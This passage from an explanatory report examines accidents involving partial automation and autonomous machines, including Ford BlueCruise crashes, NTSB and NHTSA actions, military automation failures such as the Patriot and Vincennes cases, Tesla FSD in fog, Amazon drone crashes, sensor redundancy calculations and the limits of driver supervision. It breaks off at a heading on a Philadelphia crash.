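The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds that take account of what the whole system can handle. It asked NHTSA to require three things in new cars with partial automation: automatic notification of the manufacturer after any reportable crash, a record of what the automation was doing, and driver monitoring that meets specified minimum standards. The other two recommendations asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring, to keep emergency braking on whenever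 BlueCruise is in use, and to allow less speeding.

In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked all three recipients to respond within 90 days. It cannot enforce its recommendations.

A Ford spokesperson had already told WardsAuto, a trade publication, that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Ford had also promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration", according to CarPro. Its statement about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticisms because, as Leveson argues, a system can be hazardous even when no part is broken. There was also no federal performance standard that BlueCruise could have failed to meet.

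NHTSA made no immediate comment. Thomas Chapman, an NTSB board member, accused it of a "lack of leadership", David Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA had been running its own investigation of BlueCruise, which according to CBT News examined the system's limits and drivers' ability to react when it reaches them. Such an investigation can lead to a recall, but it deals with one company's product after people have died, while a standard would apply to every manufacturer in advance.

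Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), written in November, describes NHTSA's published plans for the rest of the year. It lists proposals on tyre safety and on lamps for automated vehicles, along with workshops on recalls and aftermarket modifications, but does not mention a rule on recording or driver monitoring for partial automation. The NTSB had classified the response to its recording recommendation as unacceptable on the day it issued the recommendation, because the recommendation replaced earlier ones from 2017.

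### Warnings that reach people who do not act

Sometimes a hazard remains even after the right people learn about it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, collects military examples in *Machine Failing* (2024). The automated weapons in his examples follow fixed rules, but he expects the same problems with AI because armed forces will buy it in the same way.

One of his cases is the Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. About a week after that, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. These were three of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

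The army had already seen in training exercises that the system was bad at telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Testers had also found that it could mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radar, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in the operators' training. In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, was "puzzled" that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

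According to Ding, this happened because the warnings came when change had become expensive. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who spent decades studying Patriot crews, recalls testing an early control panel so sensitive that an insect could change its settings. The army used it anyway, because it had "already spent all this money on it". According to government auditors, the army had also gone into production in an earlier round of development even though tests had identified major problems.

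Schedule pressure can also lead companies to let hazards through. A manager who delays a product incurs a definite, immediate cost to a budget that superiors are watching. The harm from going ahead is uncertain, may come years later and usually falls on someone else. Ding notes that NASA contractors left hazards in place because they pursued quick fixes to avoid late deliveries. A company can counter this pressure by giving the power to stop a release to someone whose budget and career do not depend on the release date.

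### A buyer that listens too late

Ding's wider argument concerns how the armed forces buy software, which they have traditionally done through the waterfall model. Officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and operators try it near the end, after the contractor has fixed the basic design. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions come during the concept stage.

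In his account, involving operators late causes accidents in three ways. Contractors build confusing displays because nobody who has used such a system under stress has tried them. Contractors also miss hazards that would be obvious to anyone who knew how operators really work. And by the time operators report problems, fixing them costs too much.

His first case is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system used fixed rules to track and classify aircraft and match weapons to targets automatically. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

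The Aegis display gave an aircraft's altitude but did not show whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to subtract readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He told Ding that he had argued for an indicator of climb and descent until he was screaming at his boss. He also said that RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the navy, which came back for a single meeting of a few hours.

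Jaffe was remembering events from decades earlier, in which he had been on the losing side. Government auditors' evidence is stronger because they did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the disaster could influence anyone's judgement. They found that RCA tested Aegis at a land site where it could not fire missiles. In the tests at sea, crews could work out roughly when and from which direction a simulated attack would come. The navy therefore knew little about how operators would cope with a real and confusing threat.

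It is harder to show that earlier advice from operators would have saved the airliner. In one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received data on an aircraft that really was descending. Jaffe's indicator would then have reinforced their mistaken belief that the airliner was descending. As Ding recognises, they needed an alert that the number had changed. He also considers the possibility that the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as its altitude, in which case the indicator might well have helped.

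The crew also had only about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, and little experience of using Aegis under such stress. Ding accepts that these conditions mattered but argues that even a well-trained crew could have struggled with that display. The official investigation barely considered the design process. Its 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

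For contrast, Ding describes the software that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. An air force unit called Kessel Run had developed it in short cycles, with regular comments from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the team worked with users to make several fixes within 12 hours. Ding acknowledges that the example is limited, because the operation lasted only 17 days and an error was more likely to strand an aircraft than to shoot one down. His other cases, like those of Kroll and colleagues, ended in disaster, so they show how getting operators' advice late can lead to harm but not how often it does.

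### Who checks and who answers

A regulator or buyer needs people who can understand what a company tells it. In the cases here, a lack of ways to use experts was a bigger problem than a lack of experts. The US Navy employed specialists in how people operate machines, but did not consult them when it fitted touch-screen steering controls to the destroyer John S. McCain. In August 2017 the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The NTSB found that the design of the controls had made the crew's errors more likely.

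The navy dismissed the ship's senior officers but, according to Ding, did not hold the people responsible for the software to account. It later arranged with the contractor, Northrop Grumman, to simplify the screens and add physical throttles. Punishing a crew may make other crews more careful, but it gives procurement officials and contractors little reason to change how they work.

Where technical knowledge is scarce, a regulator may rely on companies to assess their own products. American car manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA does not have to approve a model before it goes on sale. This saves the agency from examining every design, but certification covers only existing standards, so Ford could truthfully certify the Mach-E without showing that BlueCruise could detect a stationary car at 70 mph.

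Self-certification also means that regulators may start checking vehicles only after they are in use. In September 2026 NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi already on the streets of Austin, Texas. Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to Tesla, said that the company had refused to take part in the exemption process that its rival Zoox had completed. If this is right, NHTSA had to decide whether the Cybercab was legal when it was already on public roads.

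### The risk of making rules too early

The main argument for waiting to regulate is that rules written while a technology is immature may require something nobody can yet build reliably, or force everyone to keep using the methods available at the time.

NHTSA now makes this argument about its own standard for automatic emergency braking. The rule, issued in May 2024, requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, even if it is stationary and the road is dark. At higher speeds, up to about 90 mph, the brakes need only engage. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* explains that large manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply, but NHTSA has proposed extending this to 2031. According to Land Line, a trucking magazine, the agency says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and fears that manufacturers may be unable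 to certify their cars, which would prevent them from selling them. Land Line also reports that truck drivers have complained about existing systems braking for the shadow of an overpass. Manufacturers rushing to meet a strict standard could make such false alarms more common.

A safety rule that specifies a part can become obsolete when vehicle designs change. The federal brake standard of 1995 requires a foot pedal, which serves no purpose in a robotaxi without a driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls while keeping the required stopping distances (Mondaq, *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles*). Because the stopping distances specify a result, they can apply to a kind of car that hardly anyone was planning for in 1995.

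The Vincennes case also gives the argument some support. The Pentagon's software standard limited designers' and users' freedom to revise the first specification of Aegis, and so helped to keep a poor display in place. Ding wants operators involved early and specifications that can change, which is different from wanting more requirements at the start.

The BlueCruise crashes provide evidence for both sides. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at night at the speeds in these crashes. A standard requiring this of a 2022 car might have been impossible to meet, although NHTSA's research in 2020 had indicated that tests at higher speeds were feasible.

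Even the 2024 rule would not have guaranteed a better outcome. The NTSB calculated that if the car in San Antonio had begun braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the other car at about 39 mph instead of 74. That would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But the NTSB called this benefit speculative because the rule does not specify how early the brakes must engage above 62 mph.

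Regulators could have reduced the risk without requiring better sensors or other new technology by limiting hands-free driving to speeds that emergency braking can handle. Drivers would have lost some convenience, and manufacturers could have qualified for a higher limit by improving their systems.

The argument that regulation freezes immature technology is weakest against rules on recording and reporting. A list of required data can go out of date and costs money to implement, but it leaves engineers free to change how a car steers, brakes and monitors its driver. The data would also help NHTSA decide when a braking standard is achievable. Immature technology is therefore a reason to collect crash data early, and it does not justify NHTSA's 2025 decision to drop its planned rule.

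## Design of the machine: wrong inputs, missing checks and unsafe responses

A machine can cause an accident while working as designed. At Tempe, for example, Uber's engineers had written the software to discard an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It did this with Elaine Herzberg, so a new car of the same design would have hit her too.

Designers decide what a machine can sense and recognise, how it checks an input that may be wrong, and what it does when its information is too poor to act on. A mistake in any of these decisions can cause a crash.

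### Driving into fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a partial automation system that relies only on cameras. When fog or low sun degrades the camera image, the perception model finds fewer objects, and the planning software cannot distinguish an empty road from one where the model has missed a car. A car that depends on cameras therefore needs a separate program to estimate how well they are working, so that the car can slow down or warn the driver.

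A warning must leave the driver enough time to react and brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a lorry that has stopped in fog. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 75 metres, so the warning must come at least 120 metres from the lorry. If the fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, the camera cannot detect the lorry in time, and the car should already have slowed to about 19 metres per second (70 km/h) because of the fog.

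Tesla used to combine cameras with radar, whose radio waves pass through fog and are unaffected by glare. In mid-2021 it began switching to cameras alone, and it sent its cars a program to detect when the cameras were working poorly. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines whether that program works. The agency opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to the electric-vehicle website Electrek. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

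NHTSA has counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It alleges that in the crashes it reviewed, the program failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), which set out the scope of the inquiry for Tesla, referred to such conditions as "relatively common traffic occurrences".

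Tesla began work on an improved version of the program on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. It told the agency that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. By Tesla's own analysis, the other six would probably have happened anyway, and an earlier alert can affect a crash without preventing it. Tesla made a stronger claim in public on an earnings call in April 2025, when it said that a technique it called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the problem of glare.

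When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the improved software or which cars had it. It suspected that this version also failed in glare and fog, and it planned to analyse six more recent incidents. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters.

These are still allegations. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise concerns", but it had not found a defect. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. In July 2026, Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) still described a recall as a possibility. Crashes also need individual investigation. The same article reports that a driver whose Tesla had killed a woman in her home in Katy,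 Texas, told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

It is also hard to estimate from nine crashes how often FSD fails in fog, because NHTSA's figures do not include the distance driven in fog. The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

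The alleged defect is the failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA has not claimed that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar might not have done so, since Ford has admitted that radar and cameras together could not reliably recognise a stationary car at night and at high speed. But by removing radar, Tesla made the cars' safety in fog depend more on the warning program and the driver.

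### The drones that switched off their motors in the air

Fog reduces the information a camera can capture. A sensor can also give a definite but false reading, and the result then depends on whether the machine checks the reading against anything else.

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software for its MK30 delivery drone at the company's range in Pendleton, Oregon. The MK30 takes off, flies and lands by itself. Bloomberg's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that one of the drones dropped its package, flew back to the landing pad, cut the power to all six propellers while it was still 217 feet (66 metres) up, and crashed. Four minutes later another MK30 did the same from 183 feet (56 metres).

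According to NTSB documents reviewed by Bloomberg, the drones' lidar gave false readings, and the software registered a landing. It then stopped the motors, as it should after a real landing. The documents attributed the false readings to a software update that had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain.

RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* includes a copy of one drone's record, in which the NTSB's official probable cause is "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. This supports the main part of Bloomberg's account but does not mention the rain, the lidar or any missing sensor.

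Rain is the most doubtful part of the story, while the false altitude and the software update are much better established. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Engadget's *Amazon puts its drone deliveries on hold following two crash incidents* says that Amazon had linked the crashes to light rain, but it was relaying an earlier Bloomberg report, so it is not independent confirmation.

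As an extra safeguard, Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath, called squat switches, which the ground pushed in when the drone landed. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the software accepted a landing only if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. Amazon's engineers left the switches off the MK30. Bloomberg could not establish why, but suggested they may have wanted to save money and weight, or no longer needed the switches because the MK30 drops packages from the air instead of landing in gardens.

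If the source is right about the voting rule, the switches would probably have prevented both crashes, because two switches that had touched nothing would have outvoted a false lidar reading. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented an accident. She also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor.

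Software can also check a reading without an extra sensor. For example, a drone that is 66 metres up and descending at 3 metres per second needs 22 seconds to reach the ground. If its lidar suddenly indicates that it has landed, the software can reject the reading as physically impossible. This check would not catch a false reading that changed as gradually as a real descent. Still, the MK30's design can be criticised for more than the missing switches, because its software stopped the motors in response to a false altitude and no other check prevented it.

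Better checks of the update before flight might have caught the fault. The crashes happened on a closed range, where Amazon expects to lose aircraft, but the drones that delivered to customers had a related weakness. In early 2025 Amazon wrote that dust around Phoenix could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in "extremely rare cases", give a drone a wrong reading of its height above the ground. It said that this had never caused a safety problem and that it had voluntarily paused deliveries to make improvements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the changes in March 2025. Kudrna said that the drone now used several sensor inputs, so one wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident.

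### Combining sensors well and badly

Squat switches do not help if the software combines them badly with other signals. In June 2019, Aurora Flight Sciences was testing an unmanned prototype of a small passenger aircraft at Manassas, Virginia. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a fixed-rule landing system that set the eight lift motors to idle when either the squat switches closed or the system detected a jolt. During the descent, the airframe vibrated more strongly than it had in the measurements engineers used to set the jolt threshold. The system treated the vibration as a touchdown and idled the motors, and the aircraft fell onto the runway. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, but the landing system did not use it to detect the ground in that test.

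The rule for combining the signals therefore matters as much as the number of sensors. Suppose each sensor falsely indicates a landing on one flight in 1,000, and misses a real landing just as often. If the sensors fail independently, the rules compare as follows.

| The software accepts a landing if it gets a signal from | Motors stop in the air | Motors keep running on the ground |
|---|---|---|
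| The only sensor | 1 in 1,000 flights | 1 in 1,000 flights |
| Either of two sensors | About 1 in 500 | 1 in a million |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 |
| Any two of three sensors | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |

Aurora's rule stopped the motors if either signal indicated a landing, so adding a signal made it more likely that the motors would stop in the air. Requiring both signals would have made this error rare, but the motors would have kept running after more landings. Spinning propellers on the ground can injure someone nearby, but on a closed airfield that is a much smaller danger than a falling aircraft.

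The worst accidents of this type involved the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with fixed-rule automation called MCAS. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. MCAS used only one vane at a time, and pushed the nose down if that vane indicated that the nose was dangerously high. When the reading was false, the pilots could counter MCAS with switches on their controls, but it would act again after a few seconds and could keep doing so for as long as the false reading lasted. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after this happened, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

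Boeing's revised software compares the two vanes, does nothing if they disagree by too much, and pushes the nose down only once for each high reading. The comparison catches a fault in one vane. The limit of one push also offers some protection if both vanes are wrong together, for instance because they have iced up.

### How much a second sensor helps

The figures in the table are for sensors that fail independently, but sensors can share a cause of failure, just as the barriers in the Swiss cheese model can.

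If two sensors each fail once in 1,000 trips and their failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in a million trips. But if a tenth of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as heavy rain, both fail on the same trip about once in 10,000 trips.

Reliability engineers often write the shared fraction as β (beta). If each sensor fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

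The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With β at 0.1 and p at 0.001, the first term is more than 100 times the second. The two become roughly equal only when β falls to about 0.001, meaning that one failure in 1,000 has a shared cause.

Adding more of the same sensor may therefore do little to improve safety. If rain disables a third sensor too, all three still fail together about once in 10,000 trips. Fixing loose connectors and other faults that affect one sensor at a time barely changes the figure either. The designer has to reduce the fraction of failures that the sensors share, for example by pairing a camera with a sensor that works on a different principle.

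The average failure rate over all trips can also be much lower than the rate in bad conditions. If heavy rain falls on one trip in 20 and causes all the shared failures, both sensors fail on about one rainy trip in 500. A company that tested mainly in dry weather would see almost none of these failures.

A component and its backup can also fail together for reasons other than weather. Amazon gives the example of both drawing on the same power source, which its engineers try to eliminate. The engineers also disable the MK30 drone's main flight computer during tests to confirm that a backup takes over. The backup protects the drone if the main computer breaks, but it would not help against a false altitude if both computers used the same reading.

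Drones in a fleet run the same software, so one fault can crash several of them, as the two crashes four minutes apart at Pendleton illustrate. On 1 October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. According to FLYING, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association said that this seemed to indicate a systemic problem. The NTSB's preliminary reports did not establish the cause. Amazon plans its drones' routes around known obstacles such as buildings and power lines, but a crane may appear after the company has mapped the area, and the drone then has to detect it with its own sensors. If the first drone's sensors missed the crane, a second drone with the same sensors and software was likely to miss it too.

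Collisions can also defeat several safeguards at once. Amazon says that no single failure can make the MK30 lose control, but DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, objects that this claim covers motors, not collisions with crane booms. In November 2026, after making a delivery in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, an MK30 rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a garage (Mint, *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*). The crash injured nobody, and the FAA is investigating.

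DroneXL wants Amazon to fit its drones with parachutes, as its rival Zipline does. In July 2026, one of Zipline's drones came down under its parachute in a street in Greenville, Texas. A parachute is a good backup because it can work after the motors have failed, whatever the cause. But it needs height to open, so it would probably be of little use to a drone that hits a cable just above a garden. The drones at Pendleton were higher, but their main software had wrongly concluded that they were already on the ground, so a parachute would have worked only if it had its own trigger.

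### The case against more sensors

Each additional sensor adds expense, weight and another part that can fail. Bloomberg notes that engineers often remove parts they consider redundant as a product matures, and that technology companies have bet on software that gets more out of cameras and other sensors. On this view, it is better to make one kind of sensor work very well than to reconcile several mediocre ones.

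Some of the evidence supports this. The jolt detector on Aurora's aircraft caused the crash, and at Tempe the Volvo's radar could not run alongside Uber's because the two might have interfered with each other. Sensors can also contradict each other, and the software may then rely on the wrong one. When a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023, its lidar had correctly detected the bus. According to Cummings's article in IEEE Spectrum, a model that assumed a bus of normal length rejected the lidar data.

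These cases show that extra sensors need careful integration, but they are not a good argument for relying on a single sensor. A machine with one sensor avoids conflicting readings only because it has no second reading to contradict a false one. In the Cruise crash, the additional sensor measured the bus's position correctly. The designers' mistake was to let a guess about the bus's length override that direct measurement.

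The stronger version of the objection is that two sensors can reveal that one of them is wrong without revealing which. This is tolerable on the 737 MAX because MCAS can do nothing and the pilots can fly without it. A car travelling at 70 mph, however, still needs information about the road ahead. If its camera detects an obstacle and its radar does not, the software has to choose between braking and driving on, and either could be wrong. An extra sensor is therefore most useful when the machine can respond safely to a disagreement.

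### When stopping is dangerous

Cummings writes that companies have designed self-driving cars to stop as soon as they can no longer resolve an uncertainty. This makes sense on a quiet street, since a stationary car is unlikely to run anyone over. In traffic, whether stopping is safe depends on where the car stops and who is behind it.

In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn between two oncoming cars. Its planned path was feasible, according to a report by Michael Woon, a car safety expert whom Cummings cites. Halfway through the turn, its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius in the right-hand lane would turn. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius drove straight on and hit it, injuring passengers in both cars.

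Cummings says that the Prius was going too fast to make the turn. Software can check for this, because a car following a curve of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. In a hypothetical example, a car taking a curve of radius 10 metres at 18 metres per second (65 km/h) would need about 32 metres per second squared, around four times what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. Such a check would have ruled out the prediction, much as a check on the rate of descent could rule out a sudden landing from 66 metres.

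But predictions will sometimes be wrong no matter what checks are in place, so the response matters too. Stopping would have been safe before the turn, but the robotaxi stopped halfway through, in the path of oncoming traffic. Finishing the turn would probably have avoided the crash. Designers who treat stopping as the safe response in every situation are in effect assuming that there is no other traffic nearby.

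Sudden braking also endangers people travelling behind. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists ran into the back of them, according to the Associated Press's *Amazon self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under U.S. investigation* (2024). The investigation covered 258 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025). An NHTSA chronology shows that Zoox sent updated software to its retrofitted test cars in July 2024 and to its driverless robotaxis in November. NHTSA closed the investigation in March 2025.

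The problem affects more than one company. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Teslas braking for no apparent reason. Cummings also writes that self-driving cars are hit from behind at roughly twice the rate of cars with human drivers. That figure does not account for the severity of the crashes or any collisions that cautious braking prevents, so it does not show that self-driving cars are more dangerous overall.

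Uber's engineers at Tempe, by contrast, worried about false alarms and made their car wait a second before braking. No fixed setting suits every situation, because the harm done by an unnecessary stop varies. If an unnecessary stop does harm F and failing to brake for a real obstacle does harm M, the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds F/(F + M). If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for nothing on an empty road, that threshold is about 0.1 per cent. With a motorcycle close behind, an unnecessary stop is much more harmful. If hitting the pedestrian is then only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to nearly 5 per cent. The software therefore needs data on what is behind the car as well as what is in front.

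A car that has stopped safely may still be in the wrong place. Robotaxis have blocked intersections and got in the way of emergency vehicles, and one driver became trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre. Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. Its software needed to establish where she was before moving the car.

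In an emergency, the MK30 drone is designed to switch to vertical flight, scan the area below and land on a clear spot. This procedure worked in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, when a drone clipped an internet cable and then landed without injuring anyone. It requires working sensors and enough control to choose a landing place, and the drone in Huntington Woods apparently no longer had that control.

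Designers can often avoid a last-second choice by making the machine respond earlier. A car can slow down when visibility begins to fall, and wait to turn left until the gap is large enough to allow for a wrong prediction. This would slow journeys, and other drivers might lose patience. With partial automation, designers have the easier option of sounding an alert and leaving the problem to the driver.

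## Design of the human's role: supervision that people cannot sustain

An alert helps only if the driver is ready to act on it. Partial automation requires the driver to watch the car drive itself, perhaps for hours, and take over within seconds when the system fails, which few people can do reliably.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic early statement of the problem. She argued that designers see the operator as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. Taking over is also difficult, because the situations that automation can't handle tend to be hard ones and skills fade without practice. Operators get less practice when the automation works well, so they are less prepared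 when it fails.

### How reliable automation weakens supervision

A driver whose car has steered itself through hundreds of bends learns that watching it rarely makes a difference. The result is automation complacency, which the NTSB also found in the test driver at Tempe. Careful people can develop it too, and the NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes cites research on the problem in aircraft cockpits and air traffic control.

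Studies that the NTSB reviews find that drivers on real roads use phones and screens more, and look away from the road for longer, when partial automation is on than when they drive themselves. Part of the difference may arise because people switch the automation on where driving is easy. But this does not so easily explain why a later version of one manufacturer's system, which steered for longer without interruption, led to considerably more of this behaviour than an earlier version.

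Some drivers also overestimate what partial automation can do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. All three groups thought it safer to do other things with the system on than while driving manually. Depending on the manufacturer, between 12 and 52 per cent were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, though none of the cars was. Advertising may encourage this. At the NTSB's hearing on the crashes, Jennifer Homendy showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed, WDBO reported.

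A driver who has looked away loses track of the traffic. Drivers can tell that a distant car is stationary mainly because its image grows, but it grows slowly at first. At 200 metres the image widens only a quarter as fast as at 100 metres, so a driver who glances up quickly may see the car without noticing that it has stopped.

Rare hazards are also easy to miss. In one laboratory experiment, half the clips of road video contained a hazard, and people could usually spot it in less than half a second of video. In another, only one clip in a hundred contained a hazard, and people who saw the clips briefly missed 57 per cent of the hazards. A driver supervising reliable automation is in a similar position to the second group.

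Greater reliability can therefore fail to make the car safer. The crash rate is the rate of failures that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, multiplied by the share of those failures that drivers miss. If engineers cut such failures from 100 to 10 per million kilometres, but drivers relax so much that they miss 10 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, there is still one crash per million kilometres. These figures are invented, but they show why a manufacturer can't judge the safety of partial automation from the machine's failure rate alone.

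### The time a driver needs

At 75 mph a car covers 33.5 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 50 metres before braking, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 80. The driver needs about 130 metres, or 3.9 seconds' warning, to stop short of a stationary car. The car travels 168 metres during a five-second glance away from the road.

The table shows how far away a stationary car must be when the driver looks away, if the driver looks up only when an alert sounds and then brakes as described.

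| Speed | Distance needed to react and stop | Total with an alert after 5 seconds | Total with an alert after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 59 m | 160 m | 119 m |
| 65 mph | 104 m | 249 m | 191 m |
| 75 mph | 130 m | 298 m | 231 m |

A reaction time of 1.5 seconds may be optimistic for someone who has just looked up. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers looked back at the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. At 75 mph, a car travels 17 metres in the extra half-second. The drivers were steering manually, so the experiment does not measure any further delay caused by automation.

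Swerving can take less room than stopping, but it requires a free lane and a driver who can control the car.

### What BlueCruise required of its drivers

BlueCruise combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. On approved stretches of motorway, the driver may let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph but must keep watching the road.

A camera on the steering column enforces this by tracking the driver's eyes and head. The software assigns each gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or a side window, and counts only gazes at the windscreen as attentive. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually slows to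 about 6 mph or stops. But looking towards the windscreen for just 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer.

The monitoring therefore measures how long the driver looks away without a break. It doesn't measure how much of the last half-minute the driver spent watching the road, or whether the driver noticed anything.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, Ford's BlueCruise system was driving a Mustang Mach-E hands-free in the centre lane of Interstate 10 at nearly 75 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. The driver, on his way home from San Antonio to Houston, was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the lane ahead. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid it, and the crash killed the Honda's driver.

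Investigators never found out why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol level, about four times the legal limit in Texas, may have been the reason. The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds. Some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had already changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

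BlueCruise warned the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. The second alert came early enough, since the car was still about 267 metres from the Honda, twice the distance needed to stop. The problem was that the driver had to do very little to satisfy the alert.

In the last five seconds before impact, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1 and the road for 0.2. Each look at the road reset the timer, so the software classed him as attentive throughout. His first look at the road began about 3.6 seconds before impact, slightly too late to stop. If he had recognised the danger then and braked as in the calculation above, he would have hit the Honda at about 26 mph instead of 75. By his second look at the road, 1.6 seconds before impact, braking could hardly have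 helped.

The driver told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. He may well have believed it, since he had kept glancing at the road and the car had stopped warning him.

This crash fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The driver showed no signs of intoxication, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. He had driven the car for nearly 12,000 miles and seemed to understand BlueCruise. Drivers stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars too, so automation may not have caused his first glance. But a car without lane centring would probably have started to drift while he looked away for so long, and the drift would have drawn his attention back to the road.

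### Philadelphia

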